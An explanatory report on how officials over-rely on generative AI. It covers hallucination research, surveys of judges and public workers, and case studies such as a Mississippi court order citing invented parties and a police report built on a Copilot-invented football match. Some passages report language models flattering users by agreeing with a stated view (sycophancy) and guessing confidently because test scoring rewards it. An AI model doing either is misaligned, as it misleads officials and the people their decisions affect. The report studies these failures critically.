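# Automation bias, the illusion of knowledge and confirmation bias in officials' use of generative AI

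## What officials use generative AI for, and three ways of relying on it wrongly

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or sound on request. Public offices mostly use large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot. Judges and law clerks use them to look up law, police officers to draft reports, and caseworkers and civil servants to write letters and summarize long files. All of these people are officials in the broad sense that they exercise public authority or prepare its decisions. What they write can lead to someone losing a benefit or their liberty, and that person often cannot tell that AI was used. Motta (2026), in *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna*, used data from Brazil's National Council of Justice to report that Brazilian judges' use of AI has risen sharply, while only 5.5% of them systematically disclose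 it.

Officials can rely on generative AI wrongly in three ways. Automation bias is giving a machine's output more weight than it deserves and neglecting contrary evidence or checks. The illusion of knowledge is overestimating how well the model understands a matter, or how well one understands it oneself after reading the answer. Confirmation bias, which also occurs without computers, is seeking, reading and weighing information so that it supports what one already believes. Research on automation bias began in aviation, and evidence from public administration came late, according to *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (2023).

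### How a language model produces an answer

A language model writes its answer one word or part of a word at a time. It uses the request and the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next piece. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probabilities come from training, in which developers adjust billions of internal numbers until the model predicts a vast body of text well. Some tools also search for documents and add them to the request, which helps, but the model still writes in the same way. No step in this basic process checks whether the finished sentence is true, so a false sentence about a benefits rule is as grammatical and sounds as confident as a true one.

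False content that a model states as fact is usually called hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Unlike spelling, birthdays follow no pattern that a model can learn from many examples, so it has almost nothing to learn from when a date appears in its training text only once or never.

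Kalai and colleagues relate writing to a yes-or-no test, in which the model's own probabilities are used to sort a mixture of half valid statements and half plausible errors. They prove that the model's error rate when it writes is at least roughly twice its error rate in the sorting. For facts that follow no pattern, this sets a minimum error rate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. A local benefits rule is less arbitrary than a birthday, but the exact sum below which a particular scheme ignores a gift comes fairly close.

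Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but the usual scoring discourages it. Most tests of language models award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong one or "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, so developers who tune for high scores end up with models that guess when they don't know. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones, which also encourages guessing.

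How far better engineering can fix this is disputed. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites both a proof that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input and evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, meaning that their confidence roughly matches how often they are right. A model may therefore carry a usable signal of its own uncertainty, but the person reading the answer sees only the wording, which is a poor guide to that uncertainty.

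Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, measured how poorly a model's tone indicates whether its answer is right. They put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models (models that anyone may download) and found that 75.3% of the wrong answers carried no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones, 64% of the time against 40%. But the wording was only slightly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The team ran the models with reasoning switched off or set as low as possible, and the error rates should not be assumed to hold for the strongest commercial systems. The weak link between tone and accuracy may well hold for those systems too, given the incentives that Kalai and colleagues describe, but this experiment did not test that.

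### Who uses it, and for what

The best figures on judges come from a Northwestern University survey, *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026). In December 2025 the survey went to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active US federal bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges, and 112 replied. Just over 60% had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so daily or weekly. Legal research was the most common use, at 30%, followed by reviewing documents, at 15.5%. Two judges said they used AI to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions, and two said they used it to make decisions.

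With 112 replies, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way, and only six appeals judges answered, too few to support any conclusion about that group. Judges keen on AI may have been more willing to reply, or more wary of admitting that they use it. Jaitley and colleagues also did not define "AI", which led to inconsistent answers. Fifteen judges who had reported using a named tool later ticked "I don't use AI in my work". The figures for law clerks are even less reliable, because the judges answered on their behalf and some wrote that they did not know what their clerks did. Jaitley and colleagues think the judges were more likely to under-report their clerks' use than to over-report it.

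More of the judges had used the AI features of Westlaw, a legal database (38.4%), than ChatGPT (28.6%). Legal database tools draw on real cases, so they are less likely to invent cases, but it is harder to stop them from misstating what a real case decided. One judge described a clerk who finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool for a memo on the same question. Ten of the eleven cases it cited were fake, which she was well placed to notice because she had just done the research herself.

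*Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) is the widest survey of the rest of government. It appeared in November 2026 but uses answers from March 2025. Of 3,362 public-sector workers in the UK, the US, South Africa and seven EU countries, 68% had used generative AI at work. More than 70% of users wrote emails with it, and more than half used it to read, review and edit documents or to work on reports. Direct work with the public was the least common use in every profession.

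The 68% figure may not reflect current use among officials. Esnaashari and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and its members are probably more at ease with technology than the average civil servant. They did not weight the answers to match the workforce. A third of the respondents worked in education and a fifth in healthcare, so many of them do not make decisions about people's benefits or liberty. Among the 188 respondents in social welfare and housing, the group closest to a benefits office, use was 49%, the lowest of any profession. On the other hand, the figures are now twenty months old and use may have risen since, as it did in the UK between the team's 2023 survey and this one, from 22% to 55%.

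The gap between workers' use of AI and their employers' adoption of it is probably the more durable finding. In the EU countries, 65% of respondents used generative AI, while 19% said their organisation had adopted any AI. *The adoption of Generative AI in EU public administrations* (Mikalef, Medaglia and colleagues, 2026) reports the same gap from 31 interviews across eight administrations, where staff switch between approved and unapproved tools depending on which is more convenient. One of the eight, the Norwegian Labour and Welfare Administration, is piloting generative AI for caseworkers' letters and for summaries of regulations.

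### One question, three errors

An invented case shows how the three errors differ. A benefits officer is reviewing the claim of a man whose sister gave him €500 in cash to mend his boiler. The officer has to decide whether the gift counts as income. The rules vary by programme and place. One scheme may count the money in the month it arrives and another may treat it as savings, but hers ignores one-off gifts below €1,000. She types "Does a cash gift count as income?" into the assistant on her office computer. It answers in a clear paragraph that a cash gift is income and reduces that month's payment.

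Her question names neither the programme nor the place, and an experienced colleague would have asked which she meant. Sadi and colleagues tested how models handle such gaps by deleting the key detail from each of their questions, so that one about Geronimo's tribe became one about the tribe of "this chief". The models asked for the missing detail or declined to answer about a third of the time. When they did answer, their error rate rose from 39% to 52%, and only 5.7% of the answers mentioned the gap or stated an assumption. The officer's question gives a model more information than "this chief" does, but it carries the same kind of risk.

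Suppose she cuts the payment at once. The scheme's manual is open in another window and a colleague's note on the file mentions the exemption, but thirty claims are waiting and the model's paragraph reads well, so she checks neither. This is automation bias, because she has accepted the model's answer instead of checking it. She can do this without having any opinion about what the model contains.

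Or suppose she has plenty of time, and believes that the assistant contains her scheme's manual because her IT department installed it. She reads the answer twice, asks the assistant to confirm it, and gets a confirmation. She has been conscientious but has consulted the wrong source. Her mistake is the illusion of knowledge. She may also have this illusion about herself if, after reading such a clear paragraph, she feels that she understands the gift rules and settles the next few cases from memory. The assistant drafts excellent letters, which strengthens her belief that it knows the rules. But the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities of leading systems as "jagged", strong on some hard tasks and weak on some that look simpler, so good letters are weak evidence that the assistant knows the gift rules.

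Confirmation bias requires a prior belief, such as her suspicion that the man is hiding money. She types, "He took cash from his sister and didn't declare it. That's undeclared income, isn't it?" The wording invites a yes, and models tend to agree with a view the user has stated, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. In *When the Tool Shapes the Thinking*, Schlegel warns fellow judges that if a prompt signals a conclusion, the tool tends to build an argument around it. Her suspicion also leads her to pass over a sentence in the answer about exemptions for occasional gifts.

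The man loses the same money in each version, but the remedies differ. The hurried officer would have caught the mistake by opening the manual. A notice that the assistant does not hold the scheme's rules would have helped the conscientious officer, but probably not the hurried one, who never questioned the answer. The suspicious officer might have opened the manual and read only the paragraph that suited her. She needed to ask a neutral question or consult a colleague with no view of the claimant.

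The errors also combine. The suspicious officer asks her leading question, assumes the AI agrees because it knows the rules, and so doesn't check the manual. Someone who later reviews the file will see only a wrong deduction, unless the office has kept a record of what she typed. If her scheme did count gifts as income, she could have made all three errors and still reached the right decision, so a count of wrong decisions would miss them.

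### Missing what the tool left out

Cutting the man's payment is an error of commission because the officer acted on wrong advice. An error of omission is missing something because the tool did not flag it. Suppose she asks the assistant to summarise his forty-page file. Every sentence in the summary is true, but it leaves out a doctor's letter that entitles him to a supplement. She does not open the file, so he never learns that he could have had the money.

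Omissions from a summary are harder to catch than false statements. A reader can look up a doubtful sentence, but to find a missing one she has to read the file, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. This is an everyday risk, since document review is the federal judges' second most common use of AI and is also common among public-sector workers generally. One judge told Jaitley and colleagues of a worry about glossing over "some nuance" when other people or machines do the work. Another passed on a colleague's story of an AI summary of a transcript that included a witness who had never testified. Anyone who had sat through the hearing could spot the extra witness, but would much more easily overlook a real witness's absence from the summary.

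### How much reliance is right

An office could avoid these problems by banning the tool, and 20.4% of the surveyed judges formally prohibit AI in their chambers, but a ban can also delay decisions and leave people without help. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) bases its case for AI on court backlogs, overstretched legal advice services and the many people who get no help with their legal problems. In Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts*, the US district judge Xavier Rodriguez, a co-author of the Northwestern survey, describes having an AI tool draft findings of fact in a case after he had issued his own order. He estimates, from this one case, that a checked draft could have given the parties their answer in two months instead of ten. Delays are shorter but more frequent in the benefits office, where the assistant correctly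 states that the gift is exempt, the officer distrusts it, and the man waits weeks while she demands bank statements.

The aim is therefore appropriate reliance, which means following output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Following wrong output is overreliance, and rejecting right output is underreliance. The overall rate of acceptance cannot show whether an office has got there. Imagine a tool that gives 90 right answers in 100, and an officer who accepts 90 of them but picks the ten to reject at random. On average her results look like this:

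| | Answer is right (90) | Answer is wrong (10) |
|---|---|---|
| She follows it | 81 | 9 (overreliance) |
| She rejects it | 9 (underreliance) | 1 |

Her acceptance rate matches the tool's accuracy exactly, but she has caught only one error in ten. To do better, she has to tell the wrong answers from the right ones. The time and skill needed to check an output are its verification cost. Checking the answer to the gift question may take two minutes with a well-indexed manual. Checking the summary of the forty-page file may take an hour, in which case the summary has saved her no time.

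Whoever runs such a system first has to work out which of these errors are likely in the office's own tasks. They then have to test staff and the tool together before deciding which uses to allow, because a competent officer and an accurate model can still perform poorly together. One method is to place known mistakes, called seeded errors, in the work and measure how often reviewers catch them. The results show where the daily routine needs checks and who needs training. Measurement has to continue after the tool is in use, because vendors change their models and officers may stop checking after seeing many good answers. When the office discovers a failure, it has to find and correct the decisions affected, and in some places the law also requires it to monitor and report.

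## How false AI output entered a federal court's orders and a police report

Two public bodies have had to explain in detail how false statements from an AI tool got into their documents. In July 2025 a federal court in Mississippi blocked a state law in an order that named invented parties and witnesses. In October 2025 West Midlands Police, in England, gave a safety committee a report mentioning a football match that never took place. Several people at each body could have caught the errors in minutes, and neither body acknowledged using AI until outsiders pressed it.

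### The Mississippi order

In 2025 Mississippi passed House Bill 1193, which restricts diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes in public schools and universities. Teachers, professors, students, parents and organisations sued in June in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*. On 20 July the district judge, Henry Wingate, granted a temporary restraining order, which briefly blocks a law while the court considers the case.

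Much of what the order said about the case was false. Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*, lists the errors the appeals court later identified. The order named eleven plaintiffs who had never joined the case, including the Mississippi Library Association and the Black Student Union at Jackson State University, and two defendants who had not been sued. It quoted the law as using four phrases that do not appear in it, including "critical race theory". It claimed without evidence that three universities had already cancelled DEI programmes. It also cited written testimony from four people who do not appear in the court's records and who, the appeals judges wrote, "may not even exist".

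The invented details are all plausible. A library association and a Black student union might join such a lawsuit, and "critical race theory" is a phrase one would expect in such a law. Language models tend to make this kind of mistake, and readers with only a general knowledge of the subject will tend to miss it.

For three months the court did not say where the errors had come from. Then Grassley (2025), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to the judge to ask what part AI had played in them. Wingate (2025) answered on 21 October in a letter to the office that administers the federal courts. He wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant" to compile public information from the docket, the court's running record of a case.

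So the clerk had asked an AI tool to summarise material that the court held. Checking the summary would have been about as easy as any check in legal work, because the complaint names the parties and anyone with the text of the law can search it for a phrase in seconds.

Wingate wrote that drafts in his chambers normally go through several levels of review, including software that checks citations. The software also uses AI, and his clerks verify its results. This time, someone posted an early draft that had not gone through this review. He called the root cause "a lapse in human oversight". He did not explain how the draft came to be posted under his name or say whether he had read it first.

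Lawyers for the state found the errors within two days. They had reason to read the order closely because they had just lost, and they knew who the parties were. The court replaced the order on 23 July. Robinson (2026) reports in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* that the appeals judges objected that the replacement carried the date of the original and came without explanation. Wingate says the docket did record the replacement. When the state asked him to put the original back on the record, he refused and described its mistakes as "clerical". He later said he meant a failure to confirm information rather than an error of legal reasoning. He wrote that he had removed the flawed order so that nobody would cite it. The appeals judges could read it only because the state had attached a copy to a later motion, and they called themselves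 "lucky" that it had.

The corrected order still cited a decision of another federal appeals court, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, that does not exist. Robinson notes that the news site Mississippi Today had publicly questioned that citation in July 2025. The error weakens Wingate's explanation, because the replacement should have been sound if the only mistake had been posting the wrong draft. Either nobody checked its citations or the check missed an invented case. His chambers may have fixed only the errors on the state's list, but he did not explain how they made the correction. His clerks must now print every cited case from Westlaw and attach it to the final draft, a rule that would have exposed *Cousins*.

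Wingate then issued a preliminary injunction, which blocks a law for longer, and the state appealed. Vance and Bose (2026) reported after the hearing, in *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban*, that the state also asked for a new judge, partly because of the AI-drafted order. According to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*, one appeals judge asked whether the panel could be confident that made-up citations had not swayed the decision.

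On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi, threw out the injunction and ordered the district court to give the case to another judge. According to Arrington, the court regards reassignment as an extraordinary power and rarely uses it. Judge Jerry Smith wrote of "extraordinarily grave errors", and a second judge joined his opinion. The third joined only the last paragraph, which gives the result. The panel imposed no sanction. Eight months earlier the Fifth Circuit (2026) had ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 for filing an AI-drafted brief without verifying it and not being forthcoming when the court asked about it.

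It is less clear whether AI led Wingate to the wrong decision. The panel also accused him of misreading Supreme Court precedent, and Smith wrote, as a jibe rather than a finding, that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had manipulated the law. The panel had only Wingate's own explanation of how the errors arose, and that explanation covers the restraining order, not the injunction. The panel did not decide whether House Bill 1193 is constitutional, so the plaintiffs may still win. For now, they have lost their injunction, and Mississippi can enforce the law again.

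Of the three errors, automation bias has the most support here, but the evidence for it is incomplete. The clerk put AI-written text into a draft without checking it against the court's file, which looks like the failure to check that defines automation bias. But first drafts often contain unchecked material. If the clerk meant to check it later, the decisive mistake was posting the wrong document, which could also have happened with an unfinished draft written entirely by a person. The corrected order is harder to excuse, because by then the chambers knew that parts of the text were fictional.

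The clerk may also have had an illusion of knowledge. Someone who asks a search tool to summarise a docket presumably believes that it can read the docket. But federal courts charge for access to most filings, so a tool that searches the open web may have found few of them. This is a guess, because Wingate did not say what the clerk typed or what the tool returned. Without the prompts, nobody can tell whether the clerk asked leading questions. Smith's comment that the court had bent the law "apparently to satisfy a policy agenda" is poor evidence of how the clerk used the tool, because it describes the judge's rulings.

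### The match that never took place

On 6 November 2025 the Birmingham football club Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. Birmingham City Council had convened a safety advisory group, in which the police, the council and others advise on how to run an event safely. On 16 October, after the police had given their preferred option, the group advised Aston Villa to sell no tickets to Maccabi fans. Banning away fans is rare in England, and the prime minister called it the wrong decision. The group met again on 24 October to reconsider, this time with a long written report from West Midlands Police.

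The fullest account of that report comes from Sir Andy Cooke, who was then head of the police inspectorate for England and Wales. For Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, a letter to the home secretary dated 14 January, his inspectors carried out 20 interviews and received about 200 documents. He described his views as preliminary. He agreed with the police that the match was high-risk, but he found that their report contained several inaccuracies and set out eight of them:

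| Claim in the police report | What the inspectors found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi last played in the UK against West Ham, on 9 November 2023 | No such match took place |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers when Maccabi played in Amsterdam in 2024 | Dutch commanders gave the figure as 1,200 and said they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris |
| More than 200 of the travelling fans had links to the Israeli military | The police had merged several sources and stated the result as fact |
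| 500–600 fans apparently targeted Muslim communities on purpose | Fans targeted individuals, not residential communities |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Official Dutch reports record three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | There is one report of an assault on one driver |
| They threw members of the public into the river | Someone, apparently from a pro-Palestinian group, threw a Maccabi fan into a canal |
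| Several Dutch officers were injured | One officer suffered hearing loss |

A police interviewee told the inspectors that the West Ham match came from Microsoft Copilot and called it "an AI hallucination". The next day Guildford (2026), the chief constable, explained in a letter to Parliament how the force had come to use it. On 5 September the force's intelligence manager used Copilot to look up when Maccabi had last played in the UK. He or she emailed the results the same day to the silver commander, who plans the tactics of an operation, and the silver commander noted them in his plan. On 17 September the intelligence manager presented them at the first meeting held by the gold commander, who sets the strategy. The match appeared in the report for the safety advisory group seven weeks after the search.

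At each step, the chatbot's claim looked more like police intelligence. Unless the email mentioned Copilot, everyone after the intelligence manager was trusting a colleague and had no particular reason to suspect that the claim came from AI. Automation bias in the strict sense may therefore explain only the first step. Ordinary trust between colleagues was enough to spread the error after that.

The force had a dedicated intelligence structure that might have stopped the false output, but Cooke found that some of the report's material had not passed through it and that the bronze commander for intelligence had no part in preparing the report. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by members of Parliament, criticises the safety advisory group for failing to challenge the police. It also criticises Simon Foster, the elected commissioner who oversees the force.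 Foster told the MPs that he was satisfied with the chief constable's confidence in the intelligence, but in the same session he quoted at length from a Dutch inspectorate's report that contradicted that intelligence.

The errors came out because the report leaked. In November *The Sunday Times* put some of the report's claims to the Dutch police, who did not recognise them. On 1 December the MPs asked Guildford about the West Ham match. He attributed it to "social media scraping" and denied that it had come from an AI search. On 6 January he told them that the force did not use AI and that the match came from a Google search. He later wrote that he first heard about Copilot on 9 January. The Home Affairs Committee accepted that he had not misled it on purpose, but found that others in the force had disclosed the use of AI by 6 January. It accused him of "a remarkable lack of professional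 curiosity".

It is unclear how much else in the report came from AI. Cooke traced only the match to Copilot. The Home Affairs Committee, which saw confidential evidence, concluded that some key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query, but it did not say exactly which. At least one of the eight errors seems to have been human. According to the police's own records, the Dutch commanders reported about 2,000 officers in Amsterdam, and Guildford admitted that the figure of 5,000 was a "professional assumption". An officer took handwritten notes during the video call with the Dutch police on 1 October, but he threw them away after typing them up as an email eight days later, so nobody can now establish what the Dutch said.

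The group advised the ban on 16 October, eight days before it received the written report, so the report cannot have caused that decision. The match was already in the silver commander's plan by then, but the sentence about it gives only an opponent, a competition and a date, which offer little reason for a ban. On 10 October the gold commander had sent the group's chair a letter about the disorder in Amsterdam. According to the Home Affairs Committee, some of the letter's questionable information came from an AI search. Cooke found that the police did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies when they briefed the group on 16 October, but thought that the errors would have been in the commanders' minds when they decided what to recommend. AI output may therefore have contributed to the ban, but neither inquiry showed that the group would have decided differently without it.

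Later inquiries have not settled this. The Independent Office for Police Conduct said in a statement that the 24 October report "underpinned" the ban (IOPC, 2026), which fits Cooke's timeline only if the statement is referring to the reconsideration. The office is still investigating Guildford, who has since left the force, along with three officers and a staff member. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. The inspectorate's final report in September 2026 repeated the Copilot finding and called for quality checks on AI-assisted intelligence, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026).

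Of the three errors, only confirmation bias is an official finding in this case. Cooke concluded that it had influenced the content and strength of the assessments the police gave the group, and the MPs agreed. Seven of the eight errors in the table make the Maccabi fans or the disorder look worse than the evidence did, whereas careless mistakes would be more likely to err in both directions. The police had also read official Dutch reports that contradicted some of these claims, including the one about the river. Their search for evidence was lopsided too. They consulted the Dutch police but apparently not forces in other countries where Maccabi had played more recently, and they did not speak to Birmingham's Jewish community until after they had made their recommendation.

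But the finding is about how the police handled evidence in general, and it only partly applies to their use of Copilot. The force at first planned to let Maccabi fans attend, and changed its mind only after the call with the Dutch police on 1 October. The search that produced the West Ham match took place almost four weeks before that call, and its purpose was neutral: to find out when Maccabi had last played in the UK. Automation bias explains that error better, perhaps reinforced by the belief that Copilot looks facts up as a search engine does. Confirmation bias is more plausible in the AI searches about Amsterdam, because their results suited the case the police were making. Confirming this would require knowing what the officers typed and when, which neither inquiry published.

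### Similar failures elsewhere

In New Jersey, as in Mississippi, a junior member of a judge's staff used generative AI, the judge's chambers released the draft without the usual checks, and the losing side's lawyers found the errors. On 30 June 2025 Judge Julien Neals refused to dismiss a lawsuit by investors against the drug company CorMedix. Three weeks later a defence lawyer wrote that Neals's opinion misstated the outcomes of earlier cases and contained quotations that do not appear in them. Neals withdrew the opinion the next day. In a letter that October he explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, and that his chambers had released the draft by mistake before the usual review.

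Neals had a rule against using generative AI for research or drafting, but had passed it on only by word of mouth. The use of Copilot in the West Midlands was also unauthorised, as far as the Home Affairs Committee could tell. These two cases suggest that some judges who prohibit AI in their chambers may be wrong about whether their staff use it.

In October 2025 an appeals court in the Argentine province of Chubut annulled a robbery conviction because the trial judge, who had used a chatbot himself, left in his ruling its remark that the text was "ready to copy and paste". If he had deleted that remark, the ruling would probably have looked like any other. The appeals judges did not need to find a false statement, because a defendant is entitled to a judge's reasoning and they could no longer tell how much of the reasoning was the judge's own.

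An Australian case shows how much the discovery of errors can depend on who reads a document. The government's employment department paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss appointments or other obligations. The department published the review in mid-2025. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited a colleague of his with a book she had never written. He then found other invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, in which it disclosed the use of an OpenAI model, and repaid part of its fee. The department maintained that the recommendations still stood. If so, they did not depend on the invented sources, which served mainly to make the review look well supported.

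### What these cases leave out

All of these errors were unusually easy to prove because they concerned simple facts, such as whether a person was a party to a case or whether a match, a book or a court decision existed. A model's slight misdescription of a real case takes longer to expose, because someone has to read the case and argue about what it means. If Perplexity had instead left out one of the plaintiffs' witnesses, the state's lawyers might have had nothing to complain about.

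Each document also had a reader with the motive and knowledge to check it: lawyers who had lost, journalists with a leaked report, an academic who knew his colleague's work. Most official writing has no such reader. A benefits claimant who gets a letter cutting his payment can't easily check it. Errors in routine letters could be far more common than errors in court orders without causing a scandal.

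The cases therefore give no error rate, because the investigations did not count how many documents officials had prepared with AI or how many of those contained a serious mistake. The two exposed court orders could be the only bad ones among many thousands, but they could equally be two of two hundred bad ones, with the other 198 unnoticed. Disclosure would help establish how many documents were prepared with AI, but the Brazilian figures suggest that it is rare. To estimate how many contain serious mistakes, someone would have to check every claim in a random sample of documents.

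Scandals also can't show whether AI makes official work less accurate than it was before. People misquote cases and misremember figures too, as with the figure of 5,000 officers, and an inquiry that begins with a known AI error has no comparable set of documents written without AI. The officials' explanations are also weak evidence, because Wingate and Guildford were describing failures in their own offices, under pressure from politicians, and Guildford's first two accounts were wrong. Their letters are useful for tracing where an error went, but much less reliable on why a clerk or an intelligence manager believed the answer on the screen. That is easier to study in experiments, where researchers know in advance which answers are false.

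## Why officials accept wrong answers

Engineers faced this problem decades before language models existed. By the early 1980s many industrial plants ran largely on automatic control, with a person watching in case it failed. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that companies install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to make sure it is doing the job properly. She called this "an impossible task". After about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't help much, because people can copy down readings without taking them in. Strauch (2017), in a paper that borrows her title, judged that the problems she raised were still unresolved.

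Reviewing AI drafts is easier in one respect, because a draft doesn't change while the official looks things up. But she is also checking work that her office gave to a machine, often because people did it too slowly.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the classic experiment on automation bias. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment more fully. Eighty students did a simulated flying task in which they had to respond to 100 events on a map and a set of gauges. Half had a computer aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong but the map and gauges never were.

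The aid failed to announce six of the events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.4 of these, while students without it missed 0.2. On six other occasions the aid gave an instruction that the map or gauges contradicted. The students followed an average of 3.9 of these instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

They did this even though they guessed, on average, that the aid announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. So a person can rely on a machine too much while underestimating how good it is. Over all 100 events, the students with the aid did better than those without it, with 89 correct responses against 84, though Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the findings as a warning about cockpit design. Relying on the aid was mostly a good policy, but the students kept relying on it when a glance at a gauge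 would have shown that it was wrong.

### Why people stop checking

Checking takes effort, and people tend to avoid effort when a plausible answer is already in front of them. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,784 people recruited online. Each person saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure, supposedly from an AI, that they had to judge as correct or incorrect. Half of the participants only had to mark the figures they thought were wrong, while the other half also had to find and type in the right ones.

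Bengio and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that people correct fewer AI errors when correcting takes extra work. Participants did correct fewer errors, but the effect was small and did not make the results worse overall. Having to type in a correction made people more inclined to accept any figure, right or wrong, so they accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer right ones. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others.

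The kind of error mattered far more. Participants caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of those copied from the wrong row or column. When they had to understand the reporting rules to see that a figure was wrong, they caught only 31%. Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% of participants made no meaningful difference, perhaps because trying harder does not help people who lack the necessary knowledge. Invented court cases are probably likewise easier to catch than real ones that are misdescribed.

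People also check a system less carefully when it has a good record. Bainbridge expected operators to monitor a system poorly once it had worked acceptably for a long time. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, supports her with earlier research showing that the more accurate a system is, the more people trust it and the less critically they look at its output. The review also describes an experiment in which people transferred their trust in one AI system to another, but did not do the same with human teammates. An official who has had good results from a chatbot at home may therefore trust the office's assistant before ever using it.

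Beck and colleagues tested for this effect by making the first three figures either all right or all wrong, which had no significant influence on how people judged the next seven. But three figures are a very short record, and the whole task took minutes. An official may see hundreds of good drafts before a bad one, and by then checking may feel like a waste of time because it has rarely found an error.

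An employer's approval may persuade officials that a tool is reliable, as it did the benefits officer who assumed that her IT department had given the assistant her scheme's manual. There is little direct evidence for this. The closest test is in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), in which 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, were asked to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After giving a first answer, a cadet usually received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could then switch. The adviser was sometimes described as having undergone "extensive testing and training" and sometimes as still being tested.

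The cadets switched nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested. In an earlier survey, in which about 9,000 adults did the same task, the description mattered overall but made little difference to people of similar age and education to the cadets. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' behaviour as a sign of well-judged trust. But they had varied the accuracy of the advice independently of the description, so the description did not indicate whether the advice was right. Paying attention to claims about testing is a good habit only if the claims are true. An office that installs a tool without trying it on its own work may be giving its staff a similar but unfounded assurance.

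People may also feel that the machine shares the responsibility. In the flying experiment, students who agreed afterwards that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" had made more errors of both kinds. This is only a correlation, and some students may have come to this view to explain their mistakes. Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, in which a co-pilot was supposed to help watch the instruments. The pairs made no fewer errors. The co-pilots also had multiplication problems to do, so their position was fairly similar to a busy supervisor's.

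Reminding people that they are responsible has not worked well. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, tried to make pilots of highly automated aircraft feel accountable and found no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of whether the experiment had encouraged it, double-checked more and made fewer errors, but they may simply be more careful people. Romeo and Conti report a hiring experiment in which stressing people's responsibility did not make them check an AI's recommendations more thoroughly. A policy that holds officials responsible for every AI draft may therefore establish who is to blame for errors without making officials read the drafts more carefully.

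Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to "remember" seeing cues that they would have expected but that had not been there. This is another reason to be careful with officials' accounts of how they missed an AI error, even honest accounts.

### An experiment with caseworkers

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on 125 caseworkers in Los Angeles, who are much closer to benefits officials than students and cadets are. The caseworkers worked for nonprofit organisations that help people apply for benefits, and had four years' experience on average. Between May and July 2025, each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about how SNAP, the US programme that helps poor households buy food, works in California.

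The team used GPT-4 to draft questions based on the mistakes that auditors find in real SNAP cases, and two experts in auditing such cases confirmed each answer. In one of the team's examples, a caseworker has to classify a cash gift from a relative, which in this case counts as income.

Thirty-one of the caseworkers, picked at random, worked without help. The other 94 saw a suggestion with every question, displayed as if a chatbot were writing it. The researchers had prepared these suggestions in advance. They generated many answers with two OpenAI models and, with the experts' help, chose the most helpful right answer and the most plausible wrong one. This let them set the accuracy of each caseworker's chatbot at one of ten levels, from 53% (21 wrong suggestions out of 45) to 100%.

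The caseworkers without chatbot suggestions got 49% of the questions right, where guessing would have given 20–25%. Even the weakest chatbots, which were 53–73% accurate, helped on average, raising the score to 57%. Chatbots that were 80–93% accurate raised it to 73%, and those that were 96–100% accurate raised it to 76%.

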